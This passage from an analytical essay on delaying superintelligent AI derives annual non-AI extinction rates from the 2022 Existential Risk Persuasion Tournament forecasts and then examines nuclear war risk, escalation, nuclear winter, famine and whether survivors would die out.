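McAleese took his odds from Ord, so both calculations rest largely on one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament instead collected forecasts from 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, and paid them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. With AI risk excluded, the forecasts imply an extinction rate between 0.001% and 0.04% a year, depending on whose answers are used and how they are combined.

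### How the tournament worked

Most forecasting tournaments score people on events in the near future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this design works poorly for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few short-run events are a good guide to long-run outcomes. According to the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock's group would instead put superforecasters and specialists into teams and ask them for explanations that would persuade others.

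The tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had either earned that label in a 2015 study or placed at the top of later short-run tournaments. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk, general existential risk and other subjects. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute found some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than most people in their fields. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students.

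Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Teams then discussed the forecasts and wrote a joint document with the best arguments for the team's median and for higher and lower numbers, along with the points still in dispute. Participants could revise their own forecasts throughout, and the published medians come from the last stage.

The institute paid prizes for good written arguments. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so they needed another kind of incentive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and were scored on how well they predicted the others' answers. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also forecast short-run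 events well. But the method rewards knowing what other participants think, which helps only if those participants are roughly right.

The organisers kept questions about pathogens causing a catastrophe or extinction out of the main tournament because they feared that teams writing detailed arguments might produce dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. All 89 superforecasters and all 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and 7 experts completed the second. The published medians come from the second survey.

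### The medians for 2100

The table gives median forecasts of catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors). The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the pathogen figures from Williams, the AI figures and the superforecasters' totals from Hadshar, and the experts' totals from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For each named cause, the expert column includes only forecasts by specialists in that cause.

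| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Total | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

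"Other natural causes" is the tournament's category for all non-anthropogenic risks except disease. Hadshar reports the superforecasters' medians for it but not the experts'. The totals come from a separate question, so they are not sums of the rows.

The expert medians are based on few answers. Thirteen specialists gave estimates for nuclear extinction, 29 for AI, and seven for engineered pathogens. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so a single respondent effectively set the 1% figure for engineered pathogens, which makes up nearly two-thirds of the extinction risk that experts assigned to named causes other than AI.

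Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about catastrophe than about extinction. For nuclear weapons, the experts' median probability was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. For engineered pathogens, the ratios were about four and a hundred. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 1 in 80 chance that a pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, while the experts' imply a 1 in 3 chance. These ratios of medians don't describe any particular forecaster, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

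The answers on smaller disasters make the experts' position harder to understand. In the main tournament, the median biorisk expert expected no bioweapon attack by a state or anyone else to kill 100,000 people by 2050. Superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks, yet gave a far lower chance of extinction than the experts did. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes, or that experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. In the second case, some of the experts' 1% is AI risk, and a delay model that also counts AI risk at launch would count it twice.

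### From the medians to a non-AI rate

An analyst can add up the causes other than AI, or start from the total and take AI out. The forecasts cover about 78 years. For superforecasters, the four non-AI rows combine to a 0.09% chance of extinction by 2100, or 0.0012% a year. Taking AI out of the total gives

1 − 0.99/0.9962 = 0.62%

or 0.0080% a year, seven times as much. For experts, the three known rows combine to 1.55%, or 0.020% a year, and taking AI out of the total gives 3.1%, or 0.040% a year. The missing row hardly matters. If experts put other natural causes ten times higher than superforecasters did, their first rate would rise only to 0.021%.

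The two methods disagree partly because medians don't add up. Suppose that three forecasters give these chances of extinction:

| Forecaster | AI | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| C | 3.0% | 0.05% | 3.05% |
| **Median** | **0.4%** | **0.1%** | **1.0%** |

In these invented answers, subtracting the median for AI from the median total gives 0.6% for all other risks, but the median estimate for those risks is 0.1%. This gap is nearly the same as the one in the real answers, even though none of the invented forecasters believes in a danger that the questionnaire left out.

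Dangers without their own question could still explain part of the gap, since the total also covers nanotechnology and unforeseen threats. Overlap between causes would have the opposite effect. Hadshar reports that teams listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways an AI might kill people, so the same event could count under two causes. The expert calculation has a further problem because it subtracts AI specialists' answers from a total that also includes other forecasters' answers.

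The table shows the best wait under Binder's formula for each rate, assuming AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Forecasts | Method | Extinction rate, per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Adding causes | 0.0012% | 75 years |
| Superforecasters | Total without AI | 0.0080% | 55 years |
| Experts | Adding causes | 0.020% | 46 years |
| Experts | Total without AI | 0.040% | 39 years |

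If the highest rate is right, someone who waits 75 years instead of 39 lowers the overall chance of success from 98.0% to 97.0%.

All four rates are too low for a delay model because they leave out permanent ruin short of extinction. The catastrophe forecasts give an upper bound on the hazard, leaving aside cases like Ord's "world in chains". The superforecasters' forecasts for non-AI catastrophes combine to 0.076% a year, about 66 times their extinction rate. If one catastrophe in ten led to permanent ruin (an illustrative share), the hazard would be about 0.008% a year, and if half did, it would be 0.038%. The tournament didn't ask about recovery, so its forecasts can't narrow this range.

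The superforecasters' estimates for war and disease have one advantage over other sources, which is that they may mostly describe decades without superintelligence, as a delay model requires. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey after the tournament put AI extinction risk by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The increase suggests that many of them doubted it would arrive by then.

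### A hazard path from three dates

Forecasts for several dates show how the hazard changes, so an analyst doesn't have to assume that it stays constant. The median superforecaster put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.50% by the end of 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The chance of getting to 2050 without one is the chance of getting to 2030 multiplied by the chance of getting through the next twenty years. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the chances of having avoided catastrophe at the start and end of a period of *n* years, the average hazard rate in that period is

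*h* = ln(*S*₁/*S*₂)/*n*

For 2031–2050, the rate is ln(0.995/0.9817)/20, or 0.067% a year. The next table gives the annual rates for both groups, for extinction as well as catastrophe.

| Period | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: nuclear experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.063% | 0.126% | 0.00013% | 0.0025% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.067% | 0.123% | 0.00045% | 0.0050% |
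| 2051–2100 | 0.045% | 0.098% | 0.0013% | 0.0086% |

Neither group expected the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe to grow. The superforecasters' rate is nearly flat until 2050 and then falls by a third, while the experts' rate falls slightly. Spreading the superforecasters' risk evenly over all 78 years gives 0.052% a year, which understates the risk in the decades when a delay is most likely. For the ten years from the start of 2027, their chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.65% using the changing rates in the table and 0.52% using the constant rate.

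The extinction rates rise instead, about tenfold for superforecasters and more than threefold for experts. One reason may be that extinction takes time, since a war in 2029 could hardly reduce eight billion people to 5,000 by the end of 2030. Forecasters may also have expected later wars to be deadlier, and they mentioned uncertainty about how many more weapons and nuclear states there would be by 2050 or 2100. Or the rise may mean very little, because forecasters have almost no evidence for choosing between 0.001% and 0.0001%.

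The same method gives a rough estimate of how the overall risk of non-AI extinction changes over time. Superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100, while their median for AI was 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%. Subtracting the AI median from the total at each date gives an annual non-AI risk of 0.0012% until 2030, 0.013% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.007% from 2050 to 2100. The higher rate between 2030 and 2050 is hard to believe, because it appears in neither the nuclear forecasts nor those for other natural causes, and the subtraction has the same flaw at each date as it had for 2100.

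### Spread within the groups and the choice of average

Individual forecasts of total extinction risk by 2100 ranged from zero to 96%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) pools the forecasts of superforecasters and experts and converts each to an annual rate. Of the 157 forecasts, five were exactly zero, all from superforecasters, and the highest was 4.04% a year. Excluding the zeros, the forecast at the 95th percentile was about 68,000 times the one at the 5th.

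The choice of average matters when the answers are this far apart. The ordinary mean adds the forecasts and divides by their number, so the highest ones dominate it. The geometric mean multiplies *n* forecasts together and takes the *n*th root, which gives equal weight to a forecast ten times higher and one ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds does the same with *p*/(1 − *p*) instead of each probability *p*. Since 1 − *p* is almost 1 when *p* is tiny, the two geometric means should be nearly equal, and in Grilo's results they agree to three figures.

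| Average of all non-zero forecasts | Total, per year | AI, per year | Difference | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.0136% | 0.0055% | 0.0081% | 55 years |
| Median | 0.0287% | 0.0129% | 0.0158% | 48 years |
| Mean | 0.165% | 0.120% | 0.045% | 38 years |

If every forecaster adds up the yearly rates for separate causes, the mean total minus the mean for AI equals the mean for everything else, which is not generally true of medians. The means for AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease also add up to 90% of the mean total, while the medians add up to only half of the median total. This suggests that half is missing mostly because medians don't add up the way means do, and much less because some dangers had no question of their own.

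The mean is also the right average for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be correct and wants the expected danger of one more year's delay. But it gives weight to every forecast, including implausible ones. The highest forecast for natural causes other than disease was 0.885% a year, or a 50% chance of extinction by 2100. At that rate, *Homo sapiens* would have had no realistic chance of surviving ten thousand years, let alone the 200,000 it has survived. That forecast alone accounts for about 70% of the mean for natural causes, which is 0.0084% a year. The median, about 1 in 1.6 million a year, fits our species' survival record well. The highest forecast for nuclear war was also 50% by 2100, and it accounts for more than a quarter of the mean for nuclear war.

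The geometric mean has the opposite problem of being sensitive to low outliers. A single zero would make it zero, so Grilo left the zeros out, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. He supposed that participants who answered zero meant a very small number. But leaving them out removes the most optimistic participants, who made up 6% of those who answered the question on nuclear extinction. A few extreme answers in either direction barely change the median, which is a good reason to report it, though it ignores how far apart the other answers are.

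Reciprocal scores offer a way to weight forecasters instead of averaging them equally. In both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The median forecast of extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among AI experts, it was 0.24% for the top fifth, which was just five people, compared with 3% for the whole group. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because superforecasters scored higher only by predicting other superforecasters better. They may know one another's opinions because they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

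### How the question's format changes small probabilities

The institute also surveyed college graduates and tested with some of them how much the answer format affected their estimates. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. In a follow-up, respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States, and then gave the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

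Converted to annual rates, the two answers are 0.066% (about 1 in 1,500) and about 1 in 1.2 billion, which are too far apart to use in choosing a launch date for AI.

The second answer isn't necessarily better than the first. A total risk of 1 in 15 million is about 650 times lower than the risk superforecasters assigned to natural causes other than disease, so it could be right only if almost everyone who has studied asteroids and volcanoes were far too pessimistic. The examples of lightning and presidents may have led people to give very long odds, just as a percentage box leads them to give whole numbers. The public's percentages for nuclear extinction were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, which read literally would mean there is no danger between 2031 and 2050. Many people probably wrote 1% because it was the smallest number that came to mind.

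The institute tested this only on the public. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A sceptic replied that the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker one could still change the experts' estimates by several powers of ten. There is some reason to worry, because the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the two surveys, and so did their median for natural ones. The fall remained when the institute compared only people who had answered both times. The organisers had kept these questions out of the team discussions, although the main tournament included related questions about smaller outbreaks.

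### Why the groups did not converge

Experts and superforecasters mostly kept their views through four months of argument, although the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would lead the two groups to converge. On extinction from engineered pathogens they moved further apart, as the experts' median estimate rose slightly and the superforecasters' fell.

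Part of the reason is that the evidence on rare events allows very different starting points. Forecasters estimating the risk of nuclear catastrophe disagreed about how often such events happen. Most counted zero cases, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two in 77 years, and some dismissed the Second World War as exceptional. Some of those who counted zero used the rule of three, by which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly rate below 3/*n*. For 77 years that limit is 3.9% a year, far above any group's final forecast, so the forecasters must have relied mostly on their judgement about the dangers.

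Pathogens have a longer record, but forecasters disagreed about how much it still applies. Teams usually put the historical rate of natural epidemics that kill over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1–0.5% a year, and most often at 0.3–0.35%. Several teams calculated that this implied a 20–24% chance of such an epidemic by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance at 3.63%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 8.14%. Both groups thus thought that medicine and public health had made the record a poor guide, but the experts' estimate was more than twice the superforecasters'.

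General attitudes to risk also seem to have influenced the forecasts. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high ones for the others, even though a specialist in AI has no special knowledge of nuclear war. The median estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction was 0.55% among nuclear specialists, 0.7% among general existential risk specialists, 0.19% among experts in other fields and 0.074% among superforecasters. Experts who study extinction may give higher estimates because they know more about it, or because they were already worried when they chose the work, and the forecasts alone can't distinguish these explanations.

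Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the lack of movement in participants' forecasts would be puzzling if they had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do. They think it makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. This explanation is plausible for AI, where the dispute was sharpest, but two well-informed groups could also fail to converge because the arguments they exchanged were familiar and weak.

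Later work suggests that more discussion alone wouldn't settle the disagreement about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%. If someone modelling a delay already has a view of AI risk, this dispute matters less to the model than the one about other dangers. It still affects the non-AI rate whenever someone calculates that rate by subtracting AI risk from total risk.

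### What the short-run forecasts have shown

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the tournament's forecasts with results on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and more accurate than the public, but both groups underestimated progress in AI.

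The specialists and superforecasters were equally accurate over these three years, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either the 1% or the 6% forecast. It does weaken the argument that superforecasters deserve more trust on these subjects because of their record. The underestimate of AI progress makes the low forecasts of AI risk look less reliable, especially the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030. It matters less directly for the non-AI rate, through any effect faster AI progress has on how easy weapons are to make.

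Near-term outcomes reveal little about who is better at forecasting the events that matter most to a delay model. Superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and nuclear experts (only four of them) gave 2%. No nuclear weapon did, an outcome that was almost equally likely under both forecasts. If there is no nuclear catastrophe by the end of 2030, that outcome will have been only 1.005 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast of 0.5% as under the experts' forecast of 1%.

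More questions resolve in 2030, and they may be somewhat more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* counts 172 questions in all. One asks how many international public health emergencies will kill at least 10,000 people by 2030, and both groups expected about two. The institute wants to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run. If the best short-run forecasters turned out to be clearly more or less worried than the rest, that would be a reason to give their 2100 forecasts more weight, though it would still mean assuming that skill at forecasting epidemics and AI benchmarks carries over to human extinction.

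## Nuclear war: from the chance of war to the chance of extinction

The tournament's forecasters each gave a single number for the chance that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity. That number combines judgements about how likely a country is to use a nuclear weapon, how likely that use is to grow into a large war, how many people the explosions and subsequent famine would kill, and whether the survivors would die out or never rebuild. Researchers know much more about the chance of war than about recovery, but an error in either estimate changes the result in the same proportion. If a large nuclear war has a 0.3% chance of starting each year and a 1% chance of ending humanity's prospects, the annual risk is 0.003%. Counting every large war as an existential catastrophe would give 0.3%, a hundred times more.

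### The yearly chance of war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. For events that have never happened, Baum's formula, 1/(3*T*), gives a rate of 0.41% a year after 81 years. Treating all rates as equally plausible beforehand gives an average of 1/81, or 1.2%. But both methods give the same rate for a single detonation in war, a nuclear war between superpowers and a nuclear war that kills everyone, because none of these has happened since 1945. The number of years without nuclear use is therefore little help in estimating how much rarer the worst wars are.

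Near misses give some information about the annual chance of nuclear war. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, a report on the progressive American news site Common Dreams. That is one close call every three years, but nobody can observe how likely each was to end in war. If each had a 1% chance, the annual chance of war would be 0.33%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 3.3%, and the probability of going 81 years without nuclear war would have been about 1 in 15.

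Bunn (2026) recalls in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that President Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war was one in three during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the most famous close call. Averaged over 81 years, that guess alone contributes 0.41% a year to the chance of nuclear war.

Luisa Rodriguez combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* She estimated a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance of one between the United States and Russia. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that professional forecasters estimated a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022, which they thought was about the same as the yearly risk during the Cold War.

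The largest survey of specialists is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Most participants spent many hours on their answers, and the median participant wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The table gives the answers as yearly rates, along with results from three older surveys that the study describes.

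| Who gave the estimate | Event | Chance given | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security and proliferation experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50 national security experts, 2015 | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.21% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
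| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the American public, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 10% | 0.5% |

The rate for the 2015 survey is uncertain because Williams and colleagues give it as 5% over 25 years in their text but as 6.8% by 2030 in a table. The second figure works out at about 0.45% a year.

Much of the variation is because the estimates are for different events. Estimates for any use of a nuclear weapon run from about 0.7% to 2.2% a year, while those for a very large war run from about 0.05% to 0.5%. People also disagree about the chance of the same event. In the 2024 study, a quarter of the experts put the chance of 10 million deaths at 18.5% or more (about 1% a year), and another quarter put it at 1% or less over the same period. The sample included very few people from eastern Europe or East Asia, so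 specialists with direct experience of Russia, China or the Koreas barely affect the median.

Forecasters can disagree far more on narrower questions. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

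In *The difficulty of predicting a nuclear war*, Beres (2026) rejects such numbers altogether. He argues that probabilities must rest on the frequency of past events and that there has never been a nuclear war, since the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki took place during an otherwise conventional war. He is right that nobody can measure the probability as an insurer measures the risk of house fires, but anyone deciding how long to delay AI still has to act on some degree of belief, and avoiding numbers makes that belief harder to check. Williams and colleagues give an example from 1961, when the American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but described this to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good.

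### How the risk looked in 2025 and 2026

Several developments since the 2024 survey would probably have led its respondents to give higher estimates. India and Pakistan fought in 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones, which Bunn calls the first combat on that scale between nuclear-armed states. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, according to Common Dreams' *The Rulers of the Nuclear Powers Are Slow Learners* (2026). The same article reports that spending on nuclear weapons rose by 19% in 2025 to $119 billion. Medical journal editors wrote in *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* that the number of deployed weapons was rising again and that six countries were enlarging their arsenals.

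In early 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The setting reflects how worried a panel of about 20 experts is. No scale converts its seconds into a probability, so the clock can't give a hazard rate.

David Gross, who won the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics, thinks the risk of nuclear war is near 2% a year, according to *Premio Nobel de Física lanza preocupante advertencia*, a report in the Colombian magazine Semana. He tells people that their chances of living another 50 years are very low. But at 2% a year, the chance of 50 years without a nuclear war is 36%, which is not very low. The chance of going 81 years without one, as the world has, would be 20%, so the record doesn't refute his estimate. However, he has no special expertise in war, and his figure is well above the median expert's. Bunn, a nuclear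 policy specialist at Harvard, made the more modest point that even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance adds up over the long term.

The Lancet Commission's October 2026 report named nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI as the two threats with "extinction potential" this century. An accompanying editorial called the likelihood of both low.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could make nuclear war more likely by speeding up escalation, reinforcing leaders' blind spots and flooding them with information during a crisis. Delaying only superintelligence would leave those systems in use, so the rate of nuclear war during the delay might be higher than the historical record implies. An analyst who classified this danger as AI risk would omit it from the risks of delay.

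Political events can change the rate quickly in either direction. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that a war between Russia and the United States would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would double it. The median expert also thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders and reviews of safeguards against accidental launch, would halve the risk. Governments that could agree on a long delay of AI might also be able to agree on some of these policies, but the median expert gave each of the two most popular ones only a 15% chance of adoption.

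### From first use to a large war

A leader might use one or a few nuclear weapons without expecting a larger war. Bunn describes leaders who believe that limited use could save them from a devastating defeat and deter the enemy from responding in kind. The main dispute about escalation is whether they would be right. Pessimists point to the confusion of past crises and to misunderstandings between enemies. Some participants in the 2024 survey who gave low forecasts replied that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities, which they thought leaders would avoid.

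The survey allows a rough estimate of the chance of escalation. Participants said how their forecast of the chance of 10 million deaths by 2045 would change if they knew that some country would deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon, other than in a test, by 2030. The median expert multiplied it by 4 and the median superforecaster by 6.7. Multiplying the median forecasts of 5% and 1% by these factors gives about 20% for experts and 7% for superforecasters. These figures are somewhat too high as measures of escalation, because a world where someone has used a nuclear weapon is probably also more dangerous for other reasons.

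Someone could build two quite different hazard rates from the experts' answers. The experts put the chance of a deliberate detonation by 2030 at 1%, and of an inadvertent one, in which a country fires because it wrongly thinks it is under attack, at 1.3%. Those are yearly rates of about 0.18% and 0.23%. Given an inadvertent detonation, the median expert's forecast of a catastrophe tripled to 15%. Multiplying each rate by its chance of escalation and adding the two gives 0.07% a year, less than a third of the 0.25% that the experts gave when asked about a catastrophe directly. However, multiplying and adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the combined estimate, and the experts may have expected the danger to grow after 2030.

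A war between the largest arsenals would also kill far more than 10 million people. The experts thought the risk was spread fairly evenly over five rivalries, with between a fifth and a quarter of it coming from Russia and NATO. That would put the chance of a catastrophic war between Russia and NATO at about 0.05–0.06% a year, a sixth or a seventh of Rodriguez's 0.38% for any nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States. The study didn't ask about any threshold above 10 million deaths, although it notes that the rarest and worst wars probably account for much of the expected harm.

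### Soot, cold and famine

Nuclear explosions over cities would start large fires. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that rises above the weather can stay for years and block sunlight, making growing seasons colder and drier. Scientists call this nuclear winter, and it causes most of the deaths in the worst forecasts.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, modelled how six possible nuclear wars would affect food supplies. The wars would put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. The study combined simulations of major crops and sea fisheries with estimates for other foods. Xia and colleagues explain that soot spreads around the world once it is high enough, so countries far from the fighting would go hungry too.

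In the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, 100 weapons explode, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people, and famine kills another 260 million by the end of the second year, according to the summary in *Nuclear Famine* (2022), a report by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Xia and colleagues estimate that a larger war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. They found that measures such as wasting less food would help little.

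Critics dispute how much soot would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 weapons between India and Pakistan. The fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier researchers had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removes it, so the cooling was small and short-lived. When the team put 5 million tonnes at high altitude in their climate model, they got roughly the same cooling as the earlier work. The two sides therefore mostly agree about how high-altitude soot affects the climate but disagree about how much soot the fires would lift that high. Defenders of the higher estimates replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel to represent a dense city.

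Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021 (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), examined four scenarios, from a single detonation to large exchanges, but did not assess radioactive fallout. The committee found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage between the explosions and their effects on society, which leaves the dispute about soot open. It recommended that American agencies organise systematic comparisons of the competing models. The committee also wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes more and the extreme cases less, according to a trade press report, Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

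The disagreement can change the expected number of deaths by orders of magnitude. A comment under *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts expected deaths from nuclear winter at 7.32 per million people per year, or about 60,000 a year worldwide. Multiplying Rodriguez's 0.38% by 5 billion deaths gives 19 million a year, more than 300 times as many. Some of that difference probably comes from different assumptions about the chance of war and the size of the exchange, rather than about soot.

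For extinction, the dispute matters less than it seems to. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive.

### Whether the survivors would die out

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considered how many deaths would make human extinction likely within about a generation. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings, roads and climate were unharmed. She thought it very unlikely if 90% died and the survivors also faced wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

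A war that killed 5 billion people would fall between her first two cases and leave tens of thousands of times more survivors than her threshold. Stored food would keep some of them alive while they learned to farm without modern inputs. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expected more than 50 million of them to have the skills, land and tools to keep farming.

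Rodriguez's main argument is that humanity would go extinct only if every separate group of survivors died out. If 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that groups so large would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

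She acknowledges that the calculation assumes one group's fate doesn't affect another's. A 1% chance of a shared cause killing every group, such as an unexpectedly long cold spell followed by a new disease, would make the chance of extinction at least 1%, thirty times the result for the 800 groups.

Rodriguez also gives less encouraging evidence, describing European explorers, fit and well supplied, who starved in places where local people were thriving because they didn't know how to find or prepare the food there. She spent only five to ten hours researching survival without modern food, water and power, relying on popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and interviews, and calls the whole study a first step.

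Other specialists expect civilisation to collapse at a lower death toll than she does. Lewis Dartnell, who supervised her work and wrote a book on rebuilding after a catastrophe, thinks a worldwide collapse is likely even if half of humanity or less dies, and so do several academics in a Princeton group on systemic risk. They point to supply chains that are efficient but fragile. This dispute is mainly about collapse rather than extinction, since a society can lose its power grids and trade without dying out.

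The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Public Health and Nuclear Winter* notes that nobody has systematically studied nuclear winter's health effects, which could include epidemics as well as malnutrition. In the largest war scenario in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), soot at first shields the ground from ultraviolet light, but the radiation later rises above its normal level in both hemispheres. The relative increase is greatest at high latitudes and smallest in the tropics, so equatorial regions may be a better refuge than distance from the war alone would suggest.

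People could also survive a nuclear war without recovering from it. Rodriguez's study leaves out the chance that survivors live on for thousands of years without rebuilding industry, or rebuild it under a permanent tyranny. One common worry about rebuilding is that earlier generations have already burnt much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez later discussed rebuilding in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

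Estimates for this step differ accordingly. Ord put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential at 2%. The median forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2022 imply that the chance of extinction, if a nuclear catastrophe happens, is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for nuclear experts. A comment under the nuclear weapons profile by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, says that an earlier version assumed a 30% loss of humanity's long-term potential. That figure could also include lesser damage, such as AI locking in a future with somewhat worse values.

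### Multiplying the estimates

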